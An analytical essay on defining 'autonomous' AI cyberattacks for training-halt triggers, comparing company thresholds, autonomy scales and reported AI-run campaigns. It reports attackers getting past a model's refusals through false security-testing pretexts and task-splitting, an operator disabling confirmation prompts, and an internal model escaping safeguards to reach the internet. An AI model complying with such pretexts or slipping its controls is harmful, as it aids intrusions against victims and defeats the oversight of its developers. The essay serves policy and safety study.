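# How much human direction disqualifies an AI-run intrusion from counting as autonomous

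## What an autonomous-attack trigger is and why the human role matters

An autonomous-attack trigger is a clause in a treaty, a law or a company's own rules that halts or restricts the training of AI models once AI systems can carry out a cyberattack without humans. It is one form of conditional halt, in which developers keep training until an agreed danger sign appears, then stop until they can show that it is safe to continue.

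Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* has the plainest version of the idea. Signatory countries, including the United States and China, would halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. The nonprofit took the mechanism from the "if-then commitments" that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers had recommended in the journal *Science*, which take effect if a frontier model is found to have a capability on an agreed list. Other drafts give the decision to an institution. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would let a network of government AI safety institutes pause development when the risks are unacceptable. If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, a draft treaty text, would let an international body order a pause in a training run when monitoring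 finds worrisome capabilities.

These are proposals, and the US and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The slowdowns so far have been voluntary. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports two from 2026. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after an internal model got round its safeguards and reached the internet. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay its next large training run by at least six weeks, and its chief executive said no incident had prompted the delay. The same day, OpenAI proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes the first threshold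 in terms of whether developers can reliably monitor a model, without mentioning cyberattacks.

Other lists of danger signs do include cyberattack. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of international meetings of AI scientists, rules out any AI system that could "autonomously execute cyberattacks" and so cause heavy financial losses or comparable damage. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by an industry body of AI developers, records that AI companies have moved towards similar wording in their own safety frameworks. A red line of this kind becomes a trigger when someone attaches a halt to it. Whether training stops then depends on which human contributions mean that an attack was not carried out "autonomously" or "without humans", because hardly any real attack is free of people.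 Someone picks the victim, and someone may approve a stage or two or restart the system when it breaks.

### How an intrusion proceeds

A break-in to a computer network usually happens in a few stages, a sequence that security specialists call a kill chain. The attackers choose a target, then do reconnaissance, learning what machines, services and accounts the target has and where it is weak. They gain entry, move through the network towards the systems they want (collecting wider access rights as they go), and take the data. In a conventional intrusion, a person reads the results between stages and decides what to try next.

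In an AI-run intrusion, an AI system carries out most of the technical steps. The system is an agent, which is an AI model that uses software tools over many steps to pursue a goal. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes a loop in which the model makes a plan, selects a tool, uses it, evaluates the result and decides on the next step. It can chain dozens of actions this way without human input. The model usually runs within an orchestration framework, ordinary software that assigns tasks, stores progress and moves the operation from one stage to the next. The operator is the person or group that starts or supervises the operation.

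The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes one such framework that criminals have adopted. ARTEX appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. Its developer said it was for authorised security testing and withdrew it in October after reports of abuse, but copies had already spread widely. It relies on external AI models. The operator types a goal in ordinary language, the framework turns the goal into commands, and agents execute them with "minimal human interaction beyond initial objective setting." Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. However, "minimal" describes how much interaction the software requires, and the FBI does not report how often operators actually stepped in.

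ARTEX also complicates the link between such attacks and the training of frontier models. Most of the attacker-controlled copies that investigators analysed ran on Chinese models, most often DeepSeek's cheap Flash family by a wide margin. The change in July was in the framework, not the models. Halting frontier training would not stop any of those copies, and a developer who tested a model without the framework would not be testing the system that an ARTEX user has.

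### Automation and autonomy

Attacks that run without human control are much older than language models. The Morris worm of 1988 copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. NotPetya, the destructive malware that struck Ukraine in 2017 and then companies around the world, also spread by itself once inside a network. The Frontier Model Forum names both as precedents for catastrophic cyberattacks. Nobody directed either of them step by step, so a trigger that required only the absence of human direction would have been met in 1988 by the Morris worm, which contained no AI.

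What the worms lacked was any means of changing the plan. Their authors had fixed the methods of spreading in advance, and on a machine where none of those methods worked the program had nothing further to try. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, draws the relevant distinction from robotics. Automation is the execution of predefined tasks without human intervention. Autonomy requires a system to perceive its surroundings, reason under uncertainty and adapt its actions in situations that its designers never programmed. It is worth noticing where the absence of humans falls in that pair: it is part of the definition of automation. His illustration is a traditional website scanner, which crawls every page and flags whatever matches a known pattern, against an agent that decides which parts of the site look promising, writes its own test for them and interprets the outcome. (He also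 judged that no fully autonomous security system existed. That was a verdict on the tools of mid-2025, and the distinction has aged better than the verdict.)

So a workable trigger must require the system to adapt its plan as well as to act without a human. A worm that tries three methods in turn already responds to failure in a limited sense, so "adapts" has to mean working out the next step from what the last one revealed, rather than following a list that someone wrote beforehand.

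In deciding whether an attack was autonomous, the human contributions that matter are the ones people make to that particular operation, not their earlier work on the software. Mayoral-Vilches argues that XBOW, an AI tool that hunts for security flaws and that its makers advertise as fully autonomous, is largely a human achievement, because people design its prompts, build its tools and guide its decision logic. That is a fair criticism of the marketing, but it would not work as a rule for a trigger. The Morris worm had an author too, and if writing the software counted as human direction, no attack could ever be autonomous.

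### Testing a model and judging an attack

Two kinds of test can show whether the condition holds. A capability test measures what a model can do, usually in a controlled evaluation, while an event test is based on what happened in a particular real attack. The two can give different results for the same model, and each tends to fail in its own way.

Whether a model passes a capability test for autonomous attack depends on how difficult the test network is, so a clause that does not specify the difficulty leaves the outcome to whoever picks the network. Csernatoni and Pawlak report the UK AI Security Institute's results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and withheld from general release. It solved expert-level hacking exercises 73 per cent of the time and was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion from start to finish, but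 it struggled to get into a hardened environment with active defenders. It could therefore attack the first network without humans but, at least as of that spring, mostly could not attack the second.

The general problem, which Scholefield and colleagues take from the researcher Luca Righetti, is that a model that passes a test for a dangerous capability is not necessarily dangerous, although one that fails is probably safe in that respect. Even a failure may only mean that the testers used a poor prompt or a weak framework, since Scholefield and colleagues also point out that changing the prompts can shift a model's results considerably. Righetti proposes starting with the evidence that would persuade policymakers to pause development and working backwards to a test that could supply it. For cyberattacks, that probably means something like the realistic, many-stage scenarios that Just Security's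 *When AI Runs the Operations* recommends in place of idealised puzzles. The article also advises keeping such tests private or restricted, because developers who optimised against them would speed up the capability being tested.

A trigger's effect also depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that policymakers must show a model to be dangerous. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose treaty proposals Scholefield and colleagues review, would require developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety. If a test gives an ambiguous result, such as success on an undefended network but trouble on a defended one, training continues under the first rule and stops under the second, even if both treaties use the same trigger.

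The event test has the advantage of a real target, but a person's presence in an attack does not show that the model needed that person. XBOW is again a useful example, although its work was legitimate. Its staff reviewed the flaws it had found before sending them to HackerOne, a platform that pays for such reports. Mayoral-Vilches treats this review as evidence that even this tool needed a human safeguard, but the company said it reviewed the flaws because of HackerOne's policy on automated tools. The review may also have caught mistakes, but the fact that it took place does not show that the tool needed it. Similarly, in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work by the company's estimate. The operators may have done the rest because the model could not, or because they chose not to let it.

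An event-based trigger also requires someone to know what happened. In late November 2026, attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's welfare and pension payments. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the attack was "AI-enabled", citing the speed and nature of the activity. He did not make clear whether AI had helped human hackers or an agent had carried out the attack itself (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (IBTimes UK, 2026) warns against mistaking the government's assessment for a completed forensic finding. With so little established, an event-based trigger could not have been applied that week.

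A real attack that an AI carried out on a defended target without human help would prove that the capability exists, but attacks involving people would not prove that it is missing, however many there were. An event test also can't be met until somebody has been hurt, which is a drawback in a rule meant to prevent harm.

### Why anyone cares about the human role

Cyberattacks have been held back because people are slow, few are skilled, and they can change their minds. Each of these limits is a reason to watch for attacks that no longer depend on people.

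Speed is the most visible change. Csernatoni and Pawlak say the 2025 campaign compressed what would have taken months of skilled work into a few days, and the three-hour ARTEX intrusions leave defenders little time to coordinate a response even when alarms go off.

Scale may matter more. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the expertise and availability of operators limit human-assisted attacks, whereas fully autonomous systems could run continuously against many targets at once. Just Security cites Jon Bateman's study of Russian cyber operations in Ukraine, where attacks became markedly cruder within weeks of the invasion as the initial technical resources ran out and operators turned to opportunistic methods. This could reflect a shortage of people, but a shortage of prepared tools would explain it about as well. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, gives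 a sense of how many agents one person can run. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that some 17,000 people were behind its 1.5 million accounts, or nearly ninety agents each. Those agents were mostly chatting, and attacking is harder, but the ratio suggests why staffing might stop being the constraint.

Restraint is the hardest to measure. Rival states have attacked each other's networks for decades with little serious escalation, and Just Security attributes this partly to human operators who could pause, redirect or abort. An agent that spread beyond its intended scope, or appeared to be probing a nuclear command system, might start a crisis before anyone could explain what had happened. The article considers this outcome unlikely but the stakes very high.

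These reasons do not all require the same kind of human involvement. A person who sets the objective and then leaves does not slow the operation and hardly limits the number of targets, while a person who must approve each stage slows it to human reading speed. Restraint requires someone who is watching, understands what is happening and can stop it.

Some would say that a trigger should depend on how much harm an attack does and how well protected the target was, not on how much humans were involved. A pensioner whose payment fails is harmed either way. The objection is a strong one, because a trigger based on the absence of humans would miss an elite team that used AI under close direction to break into a hardened power company, yet would catch an unattended agent that got into a neglected web server. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that current thresholds generally don't address highly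 skilled groups, though these may be the ones most able to do great harm. It also finds that several company frameworks specify well-protected targets, and the IDAIS red line includes a harm condition.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, according to IBTimes UK. The weaknesses involved were not new, and the tools gave attackers nothing that ordinary criminals lacked. But the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper, which are the advantages an attacker gains by taking people out of the work. A test based only on harm or difficulty would miss this change. Such a test is also hard to apply. The Frontier Model Forum finds little agreement on what counts as a well-protected system, and the full harm of an attack emerges only afterwards. The clause should therefore add conditions on harm and difficulty to the condition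 on humans rather than replace it.

The threat the British centre describes combines human attackers, models and frameworks. Much of the gain in speed and cost evidently comes while people are still involved, so a trigger that covers only attacks "without humans" may come too late. Drafters who set the threshold elsewhere have to specify which kind of human involvement they mean.

Human direction of an intrusion has four parts. The first is approval, or whether the operation waits at an approval checkpoint for a person to allow the next stage. The second is the target, or who chose the victim and the goal. The third is the share of the work, or how many of the tactical steps (single technical actions, such as scanning a network or testing a password) were done by the AI and how many by people. The fourth is recovery, which means noticing that a step has failed and finding another way forward.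 An operator can keep some of these and give up others. For example, someone who types a goal into ARTEX and walks away chooses the target but gives up the other three.

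## How existing thresholds and autonomy scales describe the human role

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a rule that comes close to an autonomous-attack trigger. The framework sets two danger levels for cybersecurity. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release. Once a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate for such a model.

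A model can reach Critical in either of two ways. The first is that, when equipped with tools, it can find and develop working zero-day exploits in many hardened, critical real-world systems "without human intervention". (A zero-day exploit uses a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and a hardened system is one whose owners have strengthened its defences.) The second is that it can devise and carry out new strategies for entire cyberattacks on hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal".

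These phrases allow people different roles. "Without human intervention" rules out any help while the model finds flaws and builds exploits for them, but a model could do all of that without entering anyone's network. "Given only a high level desired goal" covers the whole attack and allows a person only to say what it should achieve.

It is unclear how much of the targeting that person may do. "Steal this company's customer records" is a fairly high-level goal, although it names the victim. A list of particular machines to try, in order, is close to a plan. It is also unclear whether the person may approve stages. Someone who clicks "continue" every hour gives the model no information beyond the goal, but the click is arguably an intervention. Since both branches describe what a model can do, testers could settle the matter by removing the button and running the test again, which investigators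 of a real attack cannot do.

OpenAI's definition of the High level does not mention people. It covers a model that removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by "automating end-to-end cyber operations" against targets with reasonable defences or by finding and exploiting useful flaws automatically. A model that ran a whole intrusion unattended, using familiar methods against a reasonably well-defended company, would therefore rate High, not Critical. The levels differ mostly in the novelty of the attack and the strength of the defences. A treaty that used the Critical wording as its trigger would let training continue while unattended attacks using familiar methods spread.

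The phrase in the framework that best fits an attack without human direction is "Long-range Autonomy", one of the capabilities that OpenAI studies but does not yet treat as full danger categories. It means the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, enough for a High-level threat such as a cyberattack, "without being directed by a human", including deceiving people where the attack requires it. The framework does not require a halt for this ability. A model that is High or Critical in some other category needs a report on safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, and OpenAI has left further consequences for later.

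OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), written to meet Californian and European legal requirements, repeats the High and Critical definitions as Tiers 2 and 3 and adds examples. Those for Tier 3 include "self-directed campaign orchestration", adaptation to hardened defences, and sustained end-to-end operations "without human intervention". The earlier framework applied that last phrase only to finding and building exploits, but here it covers the whole operation. The examples don't change the definition, but they describe an autonomous attack better than it does because they include adaptation, which the worms of 1988 and 2017 lacked.

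### Other companies and the claimed consensus

Meta's and Anthropic's wordings, as the Frontier Model Forum recorded them in January 2026, treat the human role quite differently. Meta's threshold is the "automated end-to-end compromise" of a corporate-scale network protected according to best practice, for example one that is fully patched and requires more than a password at login. This wording is unusually specific about the victim but does not mention human involvement. If an operator approved each stage while the AI did all the technical work, Meta could reasonably classify the compromise as automated or not.

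Anthropic's threshold is the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". The "or" makes the human role almost irrelevant. A model that makes a skilled team much more effective counts just as much as one that works alone, so nobody needs to decide whether the people who did the remaining 10 to 20 per cent of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign were essential. (Somebody might need to decide whether espionage is "destructive", although Anthropic's examples include large, hard-to-detect network intrusions.)

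This breadth makes the threshold harder to apply, because it depends on the word "significantly". Testers can find out whether a model can automate an attack by leaving an agent alone with a target, but to find out whether it enhances one, they need what the Forum calls a controlled trial, in which some people attempt the task with the model and others with ordinary tools. Someone must then decide how large a difference is significant, and the Forum acknowledges that developers have no agreed answer. A trigger based on the absence of humans avoids that problem, which is probably much of its appeal.

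Companies can also rewrite these texts whenever they like. If a treaty referred to a company's threshold by name, the company's later changes would become part of the treaty, so drafters who like the wording should copy it into the treaty text.

In its February report, the Frontier Model Forum found an emerging consensus on two cyber thresholds. The first is how far a model helps people with little expertise to mount sophisticated attacks, and the second is whether AI systems can "autonomously execute end-to-end cyberattacks without human intervention". The Forum's table of company wordings only weakly supports the second. Of the six companies in it, only OpenAI explicitly mentions the absence of people. Meta implies it with "automated", and Anthropic accepts either enhancement or automation. The thresholds listed for Google DeepMind and Microsoft concern help to attackers, while Amazon's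 describes a moderately skilled person who uses a model to find new flaws and automate their exploitation. The companies evidently agree that automated attacks are worrying, but they have not agreed to identify them by the absence of people.

The Forum also varies its description of the human role. A few paragraphs after the consensus finding, under a heading that again contains "without human intervention", it reports that most frameworks cover "fully, or mostly, automated cyberattacks with minimal human intervention". The next sentence describes an AI operator that works "without guidance". Elsewhere on the same page, the Forum counts automating just "portions" of an attack among the important risks.

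This looseness is forgivable in a survey of six differing frameworks, but in a treaty it would determine whether some attacks count as autonomous. If an operator approves one stage of a hundred-step intrusion, the attack counts under "minimal" human intervention but not under "without." "Minimal" is harder to evade by adding a single approval, but it needs a number or a description of the permitted help, and the Forum supplies neither.

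### The Astra designation

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model then in development. On 1 September 2026, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the threshold, making it the first OpenAI model to receive that rating.

OpenAI listed its main evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI assembled 20 serious flaws, disclosed more recently, in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it examine a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It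 found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working exploits.

All of this belongs to the exploit branch. OpenAI cited no result in which Astra carried out an attack through a defended network from start to finish, as the attack branch describes. It didn't need to, because meeting either branch is enough for the Critical designation. But readers could easily mistake "the first model to reach Critical" for a finding that Astra can attack without humans, when the published evidence is that it can find and exploit software flaws.

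Even for the exploit branch, the evidence does not show how much the human experts did. OpenAI calls the work on the browser and the operating system "expert-led". The experts may only have chosen the software and checked the results, or they may also have suggested where to look or restarted the model when it went astray. OpenAI did not report how often they stepped in, which is the most important figure for a condition that reads "without human intervention". A log of every message the experts sent during the test would provide it. Applying the word "many" also required judgement, because the examples come from a browser engine, a browser and an operating system.

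In the same post, OpenAI put the threshold more plainly, writing that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at the company, used the same phrase with reporters.

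"Without a person guiding each step" is a weaker condition than "without human intervention." Suppose that finding and exploiting a flaw takes 50 steps. The original wording requires that people guide none of them, while the weaker one requires only that they don't guide all 50, so a model that needed help with 10 would still qualify. Read literally, a model that needed help with 49 would too, though OpenAI surely didn't mean that. The natural reading is that the model can be left alone for long stretches. That is a sensible concern, since an operator who checks in only occasionally can supervise many attacks at once, but it is a different threshold from "without human intervention."

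The restatement was a summary for the public, and OpenAI gave both original branches a few paragraphs later, so the rule did not change. Journalists have paraphrased it just as freely. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes attacks "with little or no human guidance", which also allows some human help. People who explain the threshold keep softening it, probably because the strict absence of humans is hard to demonstrate and is not quite what worries them.

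OpenAI's next Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, fits this pattern. OpenAI built it to find and exploit security flaws, and released it to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and it "helped develop" working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. In OpenAI's practice, at least, a model can evidently be rated Critical even when humans choose its targets.

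The halt attached to the Critical level was mild in practice. After agents in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI suspended some frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. When it formally placed Astra at Critical four days later, that run had resumed, and the company judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The framework allows this because it stops development only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that OpenAI itself considers adequate. A treaty with the same threshold could have a very different effect if someone else decided when training could resume.

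OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company would "evolve" its framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security measures together across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the rewriting was already in progress, but no replacement appears to have come out by early December. The plans OpenAI has described cover safeguards and how the framework reflects future capabilities, but not whether the phrase "without human intervention" will stay.

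### The Beijing statement and a definition from 2026

Under the IDAIS red line, set at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, no AI system should be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks" that result in serious financial losses or equivalent harm. The scientists who signed it did not define "autonomously". The words "able to" make this a capability test, but the harm condition refers to results, so a tester would have to estimate how much damage an attack would do.

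The same statement is more precise about AI systems that copy or improve themselves. No system should be able to do this "without explicit human approval and assistance", so both are required. A system that could copy itself without help once someone had given permission would cross the line. Applied to cyberattacks, the wording would also cover an agent whose operator approved every stage but did nothing else. The signatories could have used this wording for the cyber red line, and a drafter who didn't want token approvals to matter could use it now.

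In 2026 researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, introduced the category of "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents". These are AI systems that can run multi-stage cyber campaigns by themselves, at roughly the level of leading criminal or state-linked hacking groups. Unlike OpenAI's exploit branch, the definition covers a whole campaign, and it is based on skill rather than on an estimate of harm, as in the Beijing statement. But "highly" makes autonomy a matter of degree, so a treaty that used the term would need a scale for measuring it.

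### Two scales of autonomy

One such scale comes from driving automation, which engineers grade from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. Mayoral-Vilches adapted these six levels to cybersecurity in the 2025 paper that distinguished automation from autonomy. At the lowest level, a person does the work by hand. At higher levels, software and then AI take over more of the planning and execution, and at Level 5 the system no longer needs a person to review unusual cases. He placed tools sold as "autonomous" at Levels 3 to 4, because they could carry out complex attack sequences but still needed people to review unusual cases and make strategic decisions.

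The scale measures how much of the job a system can handle before it needs a person. "Without humans", taken strictly, would put the trigger at Level 5. That would be very late, because some unusual case will always defeat a system, and a developer could argue almost indefinitely that its model had not reached that level. Level 4 is more workable, but in driving it means that the car needs no human within specified conditions, such as certain roads or weather. For an attack, the conditions would be the kind of network and its defences. A drafter who chose Level 4 would therefore again have to specify the target, as with the model that completed a simulated intrusion but struggled against active defenders.

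A more serious problem with the driving analogy is that an attacker can tolerate far more failure than a driver can. A car that needs rescuing on one journey in ten is not safe to leave alone, so it rightly gets a low grade on a driving scale. But an agent that gets stuck in nine intrusions out of ten without help would still break into about 100 of 1,000 similar targets. An agent at Level 3 could therefore be a poor product and still be a serious threat. Buyers of security software want to know how often it needs a person, whereas a treaty should address how much damage it can do without one.

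*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, instead grades an agent by the role its user plays, from operator at the lowest level of autonomy through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer at the highest. These roles are much closer to the wording that companies and treaty drafters use. The table sets each role beside phrases already quoted and shows which phrases would cover an attack in which the human played that role. It considers only the human role, not how hard the target is or how much harm follows.

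| User's role | What the user does | Phrases that would cover the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Directs the work and calls on the AI for particular tasks | "Enhance" |
| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the AI, with either able to take over | Also "without a person guiding each step", read literally |
| Consultant | Gives knowledge or preferences when the AI asks | Also, perhaps, "minimal human intervention" |
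| Approver | Allows or refuses certain actions, and helps when the AI is blocked | Also, arguably, "automated end-to-end" |
| Observer | Watches, and can stop the AI | Also "without human intervention" |

Strict drafters would put the line at observer, and those who accept "minimal" intervention would put it at approver or possibly consultant. An approver may just click "yes", which adds nothing to the attack, or may solve a problem that has blocked the agent, which may be what makes the attack succeed. A treaty would need to separate these two contributions. Even at the top of the scale, a person is present and can stop the agent, so an attack that nobody was watching would be more autonomous than the highest level. Both scales also start from a user who has given the system a task, which is natural for a product but leaves out who chose the goal, one of the four parts of human direction.

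Feng and his co-authors treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from what the agent is capable of. A developer can take an agent that works well alone and add a button that makes the user approve each stage. This makes the scale useful to someone designing an office assistant, who can choose the level that suits the task. But the scale is a poor basis for a treaty that halts training, because the treaty has to apply to the model and the user's role describes only one arrangement of a system. Adding the button would move the agent from the observer level to the approver level without changing the underlying model, and anyone who obtained the model could remove the button.

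The three researchers suggest closing part of that gap with a method they call assisted evaluation. Testers would give an agent a set of tasks and find the least user involvement it needed to reach a chosen success rate. An agent that succeeded as often without approvals as with them would rate as an observer-level agent, even if its developer had added approval buttons. Applied to intrusions, this method would measure how much help the AI needed instead of what people did. The result would depend on the success rate that the testers required, and the example of the 1,000 targets suggests that this rate should be far lower for attacks than anyone would accept in a product.

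## What humans and AI did in the reported campaigns

Investigators of a real attack cannot rerun it with less human help, so they have to work out who did what from the records the attackers left. The two fullest accounts from 2025 come from Anthropic, because the attackers used its Claude models and the company could examine what they asked Claude to do. It could not see what they did with other tools.

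### An extortion campaign with a person in charge

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a cybercriminal who stole organisations' data and threatened to publish it unless they paid. Anthropic calls the case GTG-2002. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", its label for attackers who misuse AI. The campaign may have reached at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal used Claude Code, a programming agent that can write software and run commands on a computer.

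The operator gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions with a cover story about authorised security testing, the operator's preferred methods and a scheme for ranking targets. Anthropic says the file was only a guide and Claude still made tactical and strategic decisions. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones and worked out how to get into the victims' networks. It chose which data to steal, then used the victims' financial records to decide how much ransom to demand, from roughly $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin.

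The operator chose extortion as the goal, set the rules for ranking victims and kept making requests during the intrusions. Anthropic illustrates these requests with simulated session summaries, in which the operator supplies access details for a company's network, drops several commercial targets to focus on a government financial institution, and asks Claude to repair attack tools and find financial systems. If the simulations are accurate, a person directed the intrusions throughout, even though Claude did the technical work.

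Anthropic's descriptions of the case are hard to reconcile. In August, Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. In November the company wrote that humans had "remained very much in the loop directing operations". Both can be true if Klein meant that Claude carried out steps at every stage while a person kept telling it what to do next. But an inspector would probably have called the attack autonomous after reading only Klein's interview, and not after reading only the November report.

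### The espionage campaign, stage by stage

Anthropic's November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes a campaign it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

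Each operation began with a person entering a target. The operators had to get past Claude's training to refuse harmful requests. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms doing defensive tests, and they split the attack into small pieces that each looked innocent on its own.

Claude then did the reconnaissance, often on several targets at once. It mapped networks, listed the services running on them and picked out likely weaknesses, largely without guidance. Klein told CyberScoop (*China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*) that Claude sent its findings to a person and did not start testing for ways in until that person had reviewed them.

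Anthropic gives a worked example of the next stage. Claude scanned a target, found a flaw, wrote an exploit for it and confirmed from the target's responses that the exploit would work. A human operator reviewed the findings and approved the exploitation. Claude then used the exploit to get in and began exploring the internal network. Claude's part took one to four hours and the operator's took two to ten minutes. The operator was deciding whether to go ahead with an attack that Claude had already prepared and tested on the victim's systems.

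Once inside, Claude collected usernames, passwords and other credentials and worked out which systems they opened. Anthropic says in its overview that operators authorised the use of stolen credentials to move through the network, but in its detailed account of this stage it says they reviewed the credentials and authorised access to "particularly sensitive systems". Under the first account, Claude could not spread through a network without permission, while under the second it would have needed permission only for the most sensitive systems.

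People also decided what data to take. In Anthropic's example involving a database, Claude spent two to six hours logging in, copying account details, creating a hidden account for later use and sorting the material by its value to an intelligence service. An operator then spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and approving the final selection. Here too, Claude had acted before the approval, downloading the complete results to a "local system". Anthropic does not specify whose system that was, but the approval may have determined what the group kept more than what Claude copied.

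Claude kept detailed records throughout, so that a new operator could take over or an interrupted operation could resume. The group apparently handed its continuing access to other teams after the first intrusions met their goals. Anthropic does not describe what those teams did, and any work they did without Claude would be missing from its estimate of how much of the work humans did.

The campaign's best-known figure is Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, based largely on the pace and volume of requests. In a shorter post with the same title as the report, Anthropic adds that people were needed at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". Klein thought the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

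The extortionist seems to have had no such decision points. Claude Code normally asks the user for permission before it acts, but in one of the simulated summaries the operator switches off these confirmation prompts. So the campaign with more human direction may have had fewer approval checkpoints. A rule that counted approvals would rank the two campaigns in the wrong order, because the extortionist directed Claude by giving it instructions and had little need to approve its proposals.

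### Ordinary software in the AI's share

Software other than Claude did part of the 80 to 90 per cent. GTG-1002's operators had built an orchestration framework that managed the stages of each attack and gathered results from many sessions. Claude also did some of the coordination, dividing the attack into tasks for other instances of itself. Standard open-source tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, did much of the mechanical work when Claude ran them.

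Running a scanner is only automation. Claude's contribution was to choose the tool, interpret the output and decide what to try next. The 80 to 90 per cent figure is therefore better understood as the share of work done without a person than as the share that required an AI. This distinction doesn't matter for a trigger based only on human involvement, but a workable trigger must also require adaptation. Anthropic doesn't report how much of the work consisted of such choices, which anyone applying that trigger would need to know.

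Most of the human effort also went into the framework. Klein called it the hardest part of the system to build, and the part that was "human intensive". Since the operators did this work beforehand, it does not count as direction of any particular intrusion, but it helps explain who can mount one. Anthropic later studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration, more than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from the rest.

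The group's working hours suggest that people may have mattered more than the percentages imply. According to Klein, its members mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently did no work on one Chinese holiday. An operation that could run unattended for days would have had little reason to stop at six. The framework may have soon reached a checkpoint and been unable to continue until someone returned, or the operators may have preferred to be present while it ran.

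### The dispute over Anthropic's account

Security researchers criticized the November report almost immediately. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as network addresses, that help other defenders look for the same attacker. He added that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes another consultant who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that the researcher Daniel Card called it a marketing stunt. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with companies and laboratories that had information-sharing agreements with it.

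His reply answers the complaint about helping defenders, at least for those with an agreement. Publishing every network address would not settle the question of autonomy, because an address can show where an attack came from, but not whether a person or a model decided on the next step. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, asked for evidence that would show this, including prompts, code samples and failures. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign, but pointed out that outsiders still did not know how often humans had to intervene, where the model had gone wrong or which tasks standard tools could have done. Anthropic's worked examples contain a little of the evidence she asked for, but not a full log.

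The objection about novelty is weaker, because Anthropic did not claim that the techniques were original. It claimed to have found the first documented large-scale attack "executed without substantial human intervention", and familiar techniques are no evidence against that. CyberScoop notes that researchers at New York University had already used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack, and Lawfare considered the use of open-source tools "exactly what we'd expect". The weak point in Anthropic's claim is the word "substantial", since a person had to approve the break-in and the final choice of data.

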